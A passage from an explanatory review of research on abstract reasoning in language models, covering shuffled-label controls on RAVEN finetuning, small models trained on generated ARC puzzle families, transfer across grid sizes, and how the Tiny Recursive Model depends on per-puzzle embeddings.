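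Yun and colleagues then tuned this copy on the new layouts, this time with the right answers. It did almost as well as the copy that had started with correctly labelled puzzles. To use invented numbers, suppose that after tuning on 80 new puzzles, the original LLaMA2 scores 30%, the copy first tuned on shuffled answers 80%, and the copy first tuned on correct answers 85%. Earlier tuning on correct answers would then add 55 points, but 50 of those would come from tuning that contained no information about the rule, and only 5 would depend on the answers being right.

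*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used a similar subtraction on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read properties such as part of speech from a model's internal representations. A probe might succeed because the representations encode the property or because the probe learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a fixed random label, trained a second probe on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. They call the difference selectivity. In these terms, the single-figure tuning produced a large benefit with low selectivity.

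The two RAVEN copies were tuned on the same words in the same arrangement, so Yun and colleagues credit most of the saving to "task-relevant tokens", the words that describe the figures. That is reasonable, but LLaMA2 had already learned what "large" and "square" mean in ordinary English. If the tuning made it more familiar with the vocabulary, it probably learned how these puzzles use the words. For instance, every panel description opens with "On an image", which never distinguishes one answer from another.

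Yun and colleagues report in their abstract that finetuning does not necessarily transfer "across datasets", but the only transfer experiment in their paper is between layouts of RAVEN. They didn't tune on ACRE and test on RAVEN, for example. They also found plenty of transfer between layouts, measured by the number of examples saved. Their negative conclusion depends on the control with shuffled answers, which suggests that most of this transfer had little to do with reasoning. They repeat the sentence about datasets on their project page but leave out the experiment.

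### Why shuffled answers might help

Training on mostly wrong answers may still help a model by teaching it the answer format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied models finetuned on hundreds of language tasks and tested on new ones. With one training example per task, the share of replies in a valid format rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy on classification tasks rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking at random from the valid answers scored 42.6%, so almost all of the improvement in accuracy could have come from learning which answers were allowed.

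On RAVEN, however, the untuned model already scored at about chance, so learning the format could add little to its score by itself. It could still speed up later training, since the model wouldn't need the first few examples to learn the format.

Training on random answers can also adapt a network to its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on photographs with random labels and then on different images. These networks learned the new images faster than networks starting from scratch. The random-label training had aligned their weights with the main directions in which the images varied, and this remained useful when the labels changed. Something similar may happen to LLaMA2's embeddings, though Maennel and colleagues studied image networks trained from scratch, not language models.

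Recent work on reinforcement learning suggests a third explanation, which would make the model look better. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned the rewards at random. They gave a partly trained language model called OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens where the problem should have been. The model's accuracy on real maths problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%.

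The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so they couldn't have taught the model arithmetic. Mao and colleagues argue that the training made the model more reliable at using an ability it already had. On this view, the shuffled puzzles could have made it easier for LLaMA2 to use rules that its frozen layers could already apply, and 80 correctly labelled puzzles then completed that process.

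The analogy is loose, because random rewards reinforce some of the model's own answers, while shuffled labels train it to imitate answers that are mostly wrong. The best of 32 runs also overstates the typical gain. In a related experiment with 16 runs for each of four combinations of model and training answers, the largest average gain was 13.7 points. But the possibility still affects how we read the control. The small gap between the two copies is evidence that the single-figure puzzles did not teach LLaMA2 much about the rules that it could use on the new layouts, but LLaMA2 may already have had some grasp of those rules before finetuning.

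### How far the control goes

Shuffling the answers breaks every connection between the puzzle and its answer, including the underlying rule and any shortcut in the dataset that predicts the answer. A large gap between the two copies would therefore have shown that something about the right answers carried over, but not whether it was the rule or a shortcut. The small gap is easier to interpret because it suggests that neither made much difference.

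This seems to conflict with Gendron and colleagues' finding that models tuned on single figures scored well above chance on most tests with new layouts. A model tuned only on shuffled answers could not have done that without further training, because it would have had no way to tell which option was right. So in their experiment, something the models learned from the correct answers did carry over.

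Both findings could be true. Training on the right answers may give a model an advantage on a new layout at first, which shrinks as both copies train on correctly labelled examples of it. Or LoRA may have stored something in the later layers that an embedding table can't hold. To find out, someone would have to test both copies on the new layouts before any further tuning, once with LoRA and once with embeddings alone.

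The result of a shuffled control depends heavily on when researchers measure it. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) describes an experiment in which BERT, an older language model, learned to sort pairs of concepts into three kinds of relation. With shuffled labels, its accuracy stayed near one third, the chance level. Such a score was almost guaranteed, because accuracy was measured straight after training on those labels. The RAVEN result looks like the opposite because Yun and colleagues took their measurement later, after the model had gone on to train with correct answers.

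The comparison is also fair only if the two copies differ in nothing but their labels. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses stricter controls than most, with the same prompts, possible answers, order of examples and number of training updates as the real training. One control also keeps the frequency of each answer the same and makes exactly half the labels disagree with the original ones. Making every label wrong would be a mistake on puzzles like RAVEN's, because a model could then learn to avoid the right answer, which would require working out which one was right.

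### Pictures instead of words

Yun and colleagues also tried the frozen model on pictures. They trained a small image encoder from scratch to turn pictures into lists of numbers that LLaMA2 could take as input in place of words. All of LLaMA2 stayed frozen, this time including the embedding table.

They used the original picture version of ACRE. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) designed it to require more than noticing which objects tend to appear when the light is on. For example, suppose a red sphere and a yellow cube appear together with the light on, and neither appears anywhere else. Either one might have switched on the light, so the right answer for the sphere alone is "undetermined".

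When the encoder received each object as a separate cropped picture, the model scored 95.5% on ordinary test puzzles, 97.5% on new combinations of properties, and 86.5% when the number of lit examples changed. The untuned LLaMA2, given written descriptions, scored 26.1% to 29.9% on the same three tests. When the encoder received whole pictures, the model's scores fell to between 71.7% and 77.7%, so part of its success depended on receiving the objects already separated.

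The other dataset, *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a system can learn invented words from a few scenes. The solver sees six pictures with captions that use the new words, then picks one of five captions for a seventh picture, so chance is 20%. With cropped objects, Yun and colleagues' model averaged 69.8% over nine kinds of task, compared with 40.6% for the untuned model with written descriptions. Scores varied widely by task. Their model scored 99.5% on words for numbers and 100% on words for colours, but 17.3% on words for spatial relations and 19.2% on a task that depends on guessing what a speaker means to point out.

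In the versions with cropped objects, the encoder processes one object at a time, so the frozen layers must relate the objects to one another. This supports the idea that those layers can be useful for unfamiliar inputs. The comparison with written descriptions is less convincing, because the picture model was trained on 24,000 ACRE sequences, while the text model wasn't trained on any.

Yun and colleagues also overstate one result. They write that their ACRE models outperform most of the specialised systems, including LRR. But in their own table, LRR scores higher than their main model, with 98.2% against 97.5% on new combinations and 99.2% against 86.5% when the number of lit examples changes.

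### Must an abstract reasoner work without adaptation?

Gendron and colleagues took LLaMA2's poor scores without finetuning as evidence that it can't reason abstractly. Yun and colleagues accept the scores but disagree with that conclusion, because they think it is too much to expect a reasoner to handle any task in any format without adapting to it first.

Yun and colleagues compare the model to an older kind of AI system that applies logical rules to facts stored in, for example, an SQL database. Most people would call the rules abstract and the process reasoning. The system would fail if it were connected to a database in a different format, but nobody would conclude from this that its rules weren't abstract. Yun and colleagues argue that abstraction creates this dependence, because general rules have to operate on some particular form of representation. Tuning the embeddings would then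 be like converting the new database into the old format.

The shuffled control partly supports this analogy. A format converter works without the answers to the queries, and most of the benefit from the single-figure puzzles did not depend on their answers. But the analogy fits the rest of the experiment less well. A finished converter works for every query, while LLaMA2 still needed correctly labelled puzzles from each new layout. Training on those puzzles could have improved its ability to solve puzzles in that layout as well as to read them.

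Yun and colleagues concede much of this, writing that tuned embeddings "might encode some task-specific processing as well". They add in a footnote that good performance after tuning doesn't necessarily mean that a model has acquired general abstract reasoning. Zhong and Andreas showed that the right embeddings can make an untrained, random network add ten-digit numbers, so choosing the embeddings is much more than a change of format.

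Their other argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *True Believers*, which is about what a system needs to have beliefs. We might describe one state of a thermostat as the belief that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different sensors and controls. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, the information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms. If its surroundings change, however, a rich enough system will detect the change and move into a new internal state that suits them.

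Yun and colleagues take this to mean that intelligent systems transfer well only if they are allowed to adapt. A device that works unchanged in many settings is more like the simple thermostat. So they argue that testing a model without letting it adapt is the wrong way to find out how human-like it is.

But Dennett's sophisticated system adapts by itself, using its own senses. In the embedding experiment, researchers used labelled examples to adapt the embeddings from outside and kept the rest of the network fixed. That looks more like attaching the simple thermostat to a water tank. Gendron and colleagues' test arguably came closer to what Dennett describes, because many of their puzzles included worked examples in the prompt. LLaMA2 could have used those to adjust to an unfamiliar rule without any change to its weights, but mostly didn't. Dennett's argument therefore supports Yun and colleagues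 less than they suggest, though they acknowledge that his essay isn't about reasoning and that adaptation needn't be limited to the input.

The distinction between competence and performance gives their side a better argument. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a system may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as when a student who knows the material panics in an exam. They describe a comparison in which people seemed to outperform language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had been prepared, with instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

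This is a good reason not to infer too much from LLaMA2's untuned scores, especially since a different parser could raise some of them by 20 points or more. But a few examples in a prompt help much less than thousands of labelled puzzles, and the more training a model needs, the harder it is to argue that the training only removed an obstacle.

Under other definitions of abstraction, a model's need for tuning counts against it. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines abstract reasoning as extracting the essential pattern whatever its surface form, and then applying consistent rules to it. A model that needs its word table retrained before it can handle plain descriptions of coloured shapes doesn't meet the first requirement very well.

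Studies of what happens inside the frozen layers could help settle the matter. Yang et al. (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that some components in the early layers of language models convert words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to one another. Components in the middle layers continue the pattern over those variables, and later ones turn the result back into a word. Yun and colleagues' comparison with the database would be much more persuasive if tuned embeddings helped LLaMA2 use machinery of this kind on RAVEN. The comparison would fail, even with a perfect score, if the embeddings led the model to some other computation that happened to pick the right options.

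Yun and colleagues think the answer also depends on why someone wants to know. An engineer may prefer a system that works on new tasks with no preparation. For that purpose, needing thousands of labelled examples is a real drawback, whatever it implies about abstraction, and needing 80 is a much smaller one. Someone else may want to know whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of worked examples. For that purpose, even 80 labelled puzzles that follow the rule may be too many, because they could teach the model the rule before it is tested.

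## Small language models trained on families of grid puzzles

Gendron and colleagues couldn't study transfer on ARC because LLaMA2 hardly learned it. Each puzzle had its own rule, so the training data had only a few examples of each rule. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate dozens of training puzzles for each rule. Their models learned these puzzles well enough to make a drop in performance on other puzzles worth measuring. The programs could also change the size of the grids while keeping the rule, which is a cleaner change than the new layouts in RAVEN.

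### How a generator varies a puzzle

The programs come from ARC-TGI, a collection of 461 generators (Lehmann, Khushbakht et al., 2026). Each generator produces one task family, a set of puzzles that share an underlying rule. One part of the generator draws a random input grid, and another applies the rule, with no randomness, to get the output grid. A third part assembles a puzzle with worked examples and a test grid, and redraws any puzzle that breaks certain conditions.

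In one family, the input grid has coloured horizontal bars scattered across it, and the rule gathers them into a stack. The number, length and colour of the bars vary from grid to grid. The stack's position (top or bottom) and alignment (left or right) stay the same within a puzzle but can change between puzzles. In the original ARC puzzle, the bars always stack at the bottom and line up on the right. A model trained on the generated family has to work out the correct corner from each puzzle's worked examples, rather than always using the bottom right.

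The conditions on whole puzzles make failures easier to interpret. In another family, the rule treats three-by-three objects differently from five-by-five ones, so the generator puts at least one of each into the worked examples. Without a five-by-five object in those examples, no solver could work out what to do with one in the test grid. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents the older RE-ARC generators, which return one example at a time, so a puzzle assembled from independent draws could lack a case that the solver needs.

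Hodel distinguishes between solving harder examples of a task the model has trained on and solving different tasks, and he considers the second much more relevant to ARC. Nishat and colleagues tested both by giving their models new puzzles from the trained families, puzzles from the same families with larger or smaller grids, and original ARC puzzles with other rules.

### Three models and their training

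The three models process text in different ways. Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion weights and, like LLaMA2, processes the prompt and its own answer as a single sequence from left to right. T5Gemma, with about 2 billion weights, first processes the whole prompt in both directions and then writes the answer. Qwen1.5-MoE is a "mixture of experts" with 14.3 billion weights, but it uses only 2.7 billion of them for any one token. The models also differ in their earlier training and maximum prompt length, so Nishat and colleagues don't attribute the differences in their results to design alone.

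The study took more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs, 624 of them to find good training settings. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, differed greatly between models. Qwen3 did best at the highest rate tried, 0.0002, while T5Gemma did best at its lowest, 0.00001, and scored close to zero at the higher rates. Using the same settings for both would have made one of them look unable to learn the puzzles.

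In an earlier experiment, Lehmann and colleagues finetuned three models on 200 families with the same settings. On new puzzles from those families, Phi-4 rose from 8% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B from 6% to 17%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 9% to 6%. They suggest that differences in architecture were responsible. However, their learning rate was a tenth of the one that later worked best for Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 54.4% with less than a quarter as many weights as Qwen3-8B. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but poor settings are at least as likely as architecture to explain Qwen3-8B's fall.

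Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.4% with LoRA and 53.9% with full finetuning, and Qwen1.5-MoE scored 32.8% and 32.6%. T5Gemma did much worse with LoRA (10.8%) than with full finetuning (21.1%), but its selected LoRA run made only 10 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the full run. Nishat and colleagues chose the settings using the same held-out puzzles that produced these scores, so the scores are probably slightly too high. They also didn't repeat runs with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret.

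### From generated puzzles to the original ARC

Qwen3-1.7B did remarkably well on puzzles from the families it was trained on. For comparison, Lehmann and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger commercial model that they did not finetune, averaged 50% on puzzles from 200 ARC-TGI generators. The two sets of puzzles weren't identical, but the small model evidently gained a lot of skill from its training.

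Very little of this skill carried over to the original ARC evaluation puzzles. The table gives each model's best score on trained families and its scores on ARC. The last column averages the model's ARC scores from all the points during training when Nishat and colleagues tested it, excluding "epoch 0" (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

| Model | Trained families, best | ARC, epoch 0 | ARC, best | ARC, average |
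|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.8% | 0.25% | 2.75% | 2.1% |
| T5Gemma | 21.1% | 0.25% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Epoch 0 appears only in an appendix, and Nishat and colleagues don't explain it. It would normally mean the model before any finetuning, and the low scores are consistent with that. Without this baseline, we couldn't tell whether 3.5% was a gain. If epoch 0 is the untuned score, finetuning added at most 3 points for Qwen3, 2.5 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.75 for T5Gemma.

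The scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a set of 400 puzzles. If so, Qwen3 went from 2 correct answers to 14 at its best, but it didn't improve steadily. It solved 12 puzzles after three epochs, 2 after five, 1 after ten and 14 after twenty-five. Nishat and colleagues picked the best scores after seeing the whole series, and they warn that these scores describe the runs but don't fairly estimate how a model chosen in advance would score. The averages are a safer guide, and Qwen3's average gain is little more than one percentage point.

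To compare this with the gain on trained families, we also need Qwen3's untuned score on those families, which isn't in the study. If that score was between zero and the larger Qwen3-8B's 9%, finetuning added 45 to 54 points. The retained gain (the share of the improvement that carries over to the other test) is then about 6% at the model's best point on ARC.

A model that could work out new rules as well as old ones would still have lost some accuracy, because the ARC evaluation puzzles are also harder than ARC's public training puzzles, the source of all the generated families in the study. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation puzzles as harder. People also find them harder, even when the output grids are the same size.

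Holding some ARC-TGI families out of training would separate the two causes much better. The held-out puzzles would come from the same kind of generator, and an experimenter could match their difficulty to that of the training puzzles by comparing untuned models' scores on both. Nishat and colleagues describe such a split but report no results for it.

A model can also score low on new rules even if it learned the old ones. Qwen3 trained repeatedly on at most 200 rules. To answer a new puzzle from a trained family, it could recognise the family, recall the rule and read off details such as the corner for the stack. It would never have to infer a whole rule from the worked examples, as it would in an original ARC puzzle. A model could therefore learn all 200 rules perfectly and still be unable to solve a puzzle with a new rule. Gendron and colleagues' pointer model might have failed in a similar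 way, by applying its old rule after the task changed.

The results on puzzles with a single worked example fit this account. Many rules are usually consistent with one example, but T5Gemma still solved 43.6% of these puzzles and Qwen3 solved 36.7%, probably because training had already narrowed the possible rules to a familiar set.

Training on generated families may still carry over better than training on the original puzzles. On ARC's evaluation puzzles, Lehmann and colleagues found that Phi-4 scored 167% higher after finetuning on ARC-TGI than after finetuning on ARC's own training puzzles, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 67% higher. They didn't report how the untuned models did, so either kind of training might have added little. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that Mistral and Llama-3 improved on their untuned versions on 100 ARC puzzles after LoRA training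 on a separate set, but stayed below 10%.

Other small models have scored higher. Li and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 synthetic puzzles, which a larger language model had made by mutating and recombining 100 hand-written programs. With two attempts per puzzle, the finetuned model solved 13.5% of ARC's evaluation set by writing the output grids directly. Training on a mixed collection of 400,000 puzzles raised this to 29.1%. Their model was larger than Qwen3-1.7B and was also trained on far more kinds of puzzle.

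### Small grids and large grids

Changing the grid size gives a cleaner test because the families stay the same, and a rule such as stacking bars doesn't depend on the grid's width. Nishat and colleagues took 123 families that could produce both small grids (up to 15 by 15) and large ones (16 by 16 or more). They trained one copy of each model on small grids and another on large grids, with 50 puzzles per family, and tested both copies on new puzzles of both sizes.

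| Model | Training grids | Small test grids | Large test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Small | 68.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Large | 51.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Small | 53.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Large | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | Small | 64.4% | 5.9% |
| T5Gemma | Large | 45.0% | 33.9% |

Nishat and colleagues compare each copy's scores on small and large grids. The Qwen3 copy trained on small grids scores 44.2 points lower on large ones, while the copy trained on large grids scores only 13.6 points lower on small ones. T5Gemma's result seems strange, since its copy trained on large grids scores 11.1 points higher on small ones.

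Comparing the two copies on the same test explains most of the strangeness. On small grids, T5Gemma scores 45.0% after training on large grids and 64.4% after training on small ones, so the change of size does lower its accuracy, but small grids are much easier for it. After training on large grids, all three models reach 69% to 75% of the small-grid score they get from training on small grids. In the other direction, training on small grids gives Qwen3 37% of the large-grid score it gets from training on large ones, Qwen1.5-MoE 30% and T5Gemma 17%.

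Some skill carried over to large grids. Qwen3 scored 24.3% on them, higher than the 21% that Lehmann and colleagues recorded for the untuned Qwen3-30B on ARC-TGI puzzles of mixed sizes. But a person who had learned to stack bars on a small grid would have little trouble on a large one, so the model either learned a rule specific to small grids or had difficulty applying its rule to large ones.

### Could the length of the text explain the drop?

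A language model receives a grid as a line of text, so larger grids make prompts and answers much longer. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 cells and a 25-by-25 grid has 625. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, so larger grids leave more room for error. Suppose a model knows the rule perfectly but gets one cell in 500 wrong, independently of the others. It will complete 82% of the 10-by-10 grids (0.998¹⁰⁰) but only 29% of the 25-by-25 grids (0.998⁶²⁵). This drop is roughly the size of Qwen3's, even though the hypothetical model knows the rule perfectly.

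To score 65% on 25-by-25 grids, the same imaginary model would need to get about 99.93% of cells right. Training on large grids might therefore have helped mainly by making the model more accurate over long stretches of text. The proportion of correct cells would help show whether this happened, but Nishat and colleagues report only the proportion of correct grids. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) reports both measures for a tiny model trained only on grid puzzles. On 210 of 302 tasks, the model got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. However, even 80% of cells can be an unimpressive score, because many ARC outputs repeat most of the input.

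Larger grids can also cause a model to fail when the experiment involves no puzzle finetuning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column. This kept the rule and the number of objects but quadrupled the number of cells. The model then solved only 8 of the 39. Luck can't explain most of that drop, because the model had solved the original puzzles in two separate tests. People's success rates on ARC, by contrast, hardly depend on grid size.

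*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports a similar problem with an even simpler task, identifying which quarter of a grid contained an X. As the grids grew towards 300 by 300, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% for two OpenAI models and to around 60% for two versions of Claude 3.7. The prompts were well within the models' limits, but the models often misread the grid at the start. Stronger models than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, may do better, but all the models tested were much larger than Qwen3-1.7B.

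When Nishat and colleagues gave T5Gemma more worked examples of the same puzzles, its accuracy fell from 43.6% with one example to 23.4% with four. More examples give more information about the rule, so the longer prompt most likely made the puzzles harder for the model to solve. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 51.9% for Qwen3 and from 20.1% to 30.6% for Qwen1.5-MoE, so the longer prompts can't have hurt them in the same way, at least over this range.

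Qwen3 scores 65.0% on large grids after training on them, almost as high as its 68.5% on small grids after training on those. So the sheer length of large grids doesn't fully explain its difficulty with them. The model does worse at lengths it hasn't trained on. The same thing happens with rules much simpler than ARC's. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on 10,000 strings of nested brackets, each at most 40 symbols long. It was highly accurate at the lengths it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped to near 50% on strings of 20,480 symbols.

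The bracket result also has two possible explanations. The model may have learned the rule but lost track of its position in a very long string, or it may have learned a shortcut that works on short strings. Training on long examples usually harms performance on short ones less than the reverse. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that models finetuned on long examples did as well as or better than models finetuned on short ones across a range of short tasks. This is consistent with the smaller drop in performance when models trained on large grids are tested on small ones.

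Larger grids also have room for more objects and wider gaps between them. A model that had learned to look for a matching bar only within five cells, for example, would succeed on small grids and fail on large ones. Enlarging small puzzles, as anokas did, and counting correct cells would help distinguish this shortcut from simple slips. Asking the model for a program would also help, because a program that stacks bars is the same length for a large grid as for a small one.

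### More puzzles and more rules

Nishat and colleagues also increased the number of training families from 60 to 193, with 50 puzzles from each, and always tested on the same 50 families. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, with most of the gain achieved by 140 families. Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.0%, and T5Gemma's from 7.5% to 13.0%.

The 50 test families apparently belonged to every training set, so these scores don't measure success on unseen rules. But they do suggest another kind of transfer, because practice on other rules helped even though the number of training puzzles for the tested rules stayed the same. The extra puzzles might have taught operations that several rules share, such as finding or copying objects. They might also have given the models more practice at reading and writing grids, since the total number of puzzles rose from 3,000 to 9,650. A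 shuffled-label control like Yun and colleagues' would help distinguish these explanations. If 133 extra families with wrong answers helped nearly as much, the benefit would have little to do with their rules.

The gain was also concentrated in a minority of the 50 families. Qwen3 improved on 19, Qwen1.5-MoE on 8 and T5Gemma on 7. Increasing the number of puzzles per family from 10 to 100 also had uneven effects. Families that were easy or hard with 10 puzzles tended to stay that way, and performance on some got worse as the number of puzzles grew.

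Qwen3's average near 50% combines very different results across the 191 trained families. It solved more than 80% of the puzzles in about 50 families and almost none in many others. Qwen1.5-MoE passed 80% in about 25 families and T5Gemma in about 10. For the rules in the top group, Qwen3 may well have learned something close to what the designer intended, at least for grids of familiar sizes. Measuring transfer separately for the rules a model had learned well would be more informative than averaging over all the families.

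Much of the unevenness seems to come from the puzzles themselves. Lehmann and colleagues found that largely the same families were hard for the untuned Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-30B failed every puzzle in 52 of 200 families, and it had also failed the original ARC puzzle in 49 of those. Counting and working towards a goal came up more often in the families that were hard for both models.

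### Writing a program instead of a grid

Each ARC-TGI puzzle comes with a Python program that solves it, so Nishat and colleagues could also train the models to write programs. They ran each program on the test input and compared its output with the correct grid. Qwen3 scored 52.3% when it wrote programs and 44.3% when it wrote the grid directly. The difference was much larger for Qwen1.5-MoE, which scored 33.7% when it wrote the grid directly but beat Qwen3 at writing programs, with 59.0%.

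T5Gemma scored 0.0% when writing grids directly and 16.1% when writing programs. The zero probably reflects poor training more than an inability to write grids. The same model had scored 21.1% on directly written grids in the search for training settings, and Nishat and colleagues used a smaller search for this comparison after finding that their earlier settings did not carry over well. Adding written descriptions of the grids and the steps of the transformation raised T5Gemma's grid score to 15.6% but lowered Qwen3's program score from 52.3% to 42.4%.

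A correct program seems to be much better evidence that a model has learned a rule than a correct grid, because it spells out a procedure that works on other inputs. Writing a program also avoids the need to copy hundreds of cells without error. But the model may have recalled the rule from training, which is a different skill from discovering it in the worked examples. Within a family, the training programs follow one template, with details such as colours filled in for each puzzle, so a model could recognise the family, reproduce the template and fill in the colours.

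Li and colleagues finetuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same synthetic puzzles, some to write grids and others to write programs. They then tested both kinds of model on ARC's evaluation puzzles, where recalling a trained template is less likely to be enough. One kind of model failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. This held when they retrained the models from different random starting points, so chance variation between runs doesn't fully explain it. The program-writing models did better at precise calculation and at combining several concepts, and the grid-writing models did better at fuzzier, perceptual patterns.

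In one version of the experiment, the program-writing model solved 18.8% of the puzzles, the grid-writing model 15.3% and the two together 26.5%. The program-writing model had an advantage, because it produced up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and discarded any that failed on the worked examples. Still, when a model fails to write the right grid, the same network trained on the same puzzles might have learned to express the rule in code. Nishat and colleagues measured the drops from trained families to ARC and from small grids to large ones only for grid output.

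### What the attention patterns add

Nishat and colleagues write that their study "does not establish the absence of abstract reasoning", since scoring grids as correct or incorrect doesn't show how a model arrived at them. They made a small attempt to examine this process through attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text as it processes each token. On a selected prompt, they blocked attention to the worked examples a few layers at a time and measured how probable the right answer remained. For Qwen3, blocking the examples in the early layers made the right answer more probable, but blocking them from about layer 13 onwards made it less probable. So in that case, the model used the worked examples rather than answering from the test grid alone.

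They also measured how widely each model spread its attention over the test grid, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attention on position i. Entropy is low when attention falls on a few positions. They chose one small-grid and one large-grid puzzle that all three models solved after training on large grids and failed after training on small ones. T5Gemma's attention became far more concentrated in its later layers after the large-grid training. Qwen3's entropy was almost the same after either kind of training, so this measure doesn't explain why it solved the two puzzles only after training on large grids.

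## Models that learn a separate code for each puzzle

The language models that Nishat and colleagues trained read a puzzle's worked examples in the prompt. Two much smaller networks, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and Vision ARC (VARC), receive only a single input grid and a task embedding when answering. The embedding is a learned list of numbers that identifies which puzzle's rule to apply. Training on a puzzle's worked examples produces its embedding, so neither network can attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. Researchers can remove, swap or compare the embeddings, which makes it easier to find out what the networks have learned.

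### How TRM uses its embeddings

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented TRM as a simpler successor to a network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). TRM has 7 million weights in two layers and applies them repeatedly. It keeps track of the input x, its current answer y and a scratchpad z. In each round it updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once:

z ← f(x, y, z)

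y ← f(y, z)

It runs three such rounds in each of up to 16 attempts to improve the answer.

HRM receives only an input grid and a puzzle identifier, and it uses the identifier to look up an embedding, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions. TRM kept this design. Before training, a program makes about 1,000 variants of every puzzle by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids and swapping colours, and each variant gets its own embedding of 512 numbers. At test time, TRM answers the variants, a program undoes the changes in those answers, and the most common results are submitted. With two attempts per test grid, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

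The embeddings take up far more space than the network. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, calculates that 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 variants each need 512 million numbers, and therefore considers TRM closer to a 500-million-parameter model than a 7-million-parameter one. So much storage for individual puzzles is a reason to suspect that TRM is mostly a lookup table.

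### Removing the puzzle identifier

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on its identifiers. A copy of TRM that ARC Prize had trained to check the original result scored 40.00% on the 400 evaluation puzzles, with the correct identifiers and one answer per puzzle. The score fell to 0.00% when they replaced every identifier with the same blank one, and also when they used random identifiers.

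Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that TRM may work like a "neural hash map", in which each embedding is a key that retrieves a procedure for one puzzle and the shared network carries it out. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't examine the network's internals.

The meaning of the zeros depends on whether TRM had trained on the evaluation puzzles' worked examples. Roye-Azar and colleagues write that the evaluation identifiers don't overlap with the training ones, but this appears to be a mistake. ARC Prize's page for the same copy of the model, *trm arc prize verification*, gives the command that built its training data, which includes the evaluation puzzles. McGovern reports that TRM's training data for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, included the evaluation puzzles' worked examples but not their test answers. The 40.00% score also suggests an overlap, because new identifiers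 would have had untrained embeddings, which would have given TRM no more information about each puzzle's rule than a blank did.

Training on worked examples is legitimate, because they exist to show the solver the rule. But TRM can't see them when it answers, so the embedding is its only information about which rule to apply. Removing the embedding is like covering up the worked examples before a person solves the test grid, and using a random one is like showing them another puzzle's examples. Anyone would score about zero either way, however well they understood the rules. We can conclude from the zeros that TRM depends on the embedding to select the rule, which follows from its design, but not whether the embedding retrieves a memorised procedure or describes the rule in terms of operations that many puzzles share.

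Roye-Azar and colleagues also measured how much voting and recursion contribute. A single pass over the original puzzle scored 29.25%, so voting over 1,000 variants added 10.75 points. With voting, TRM scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after its last. Running it for more steps than in training didn't help.

TRM therefore doesn't seem to reach most of its answers through a long chain of reasoning. Repeated refinement may matter more during training. ARC Prize found that training HRM with more rounds of refinement raised its accuracy by over 15 points, even when it had only one round at test time. A lookup table would answer almost immediately, but so would a network that could apply a well-described rule in one step.

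### How much other puzzles help

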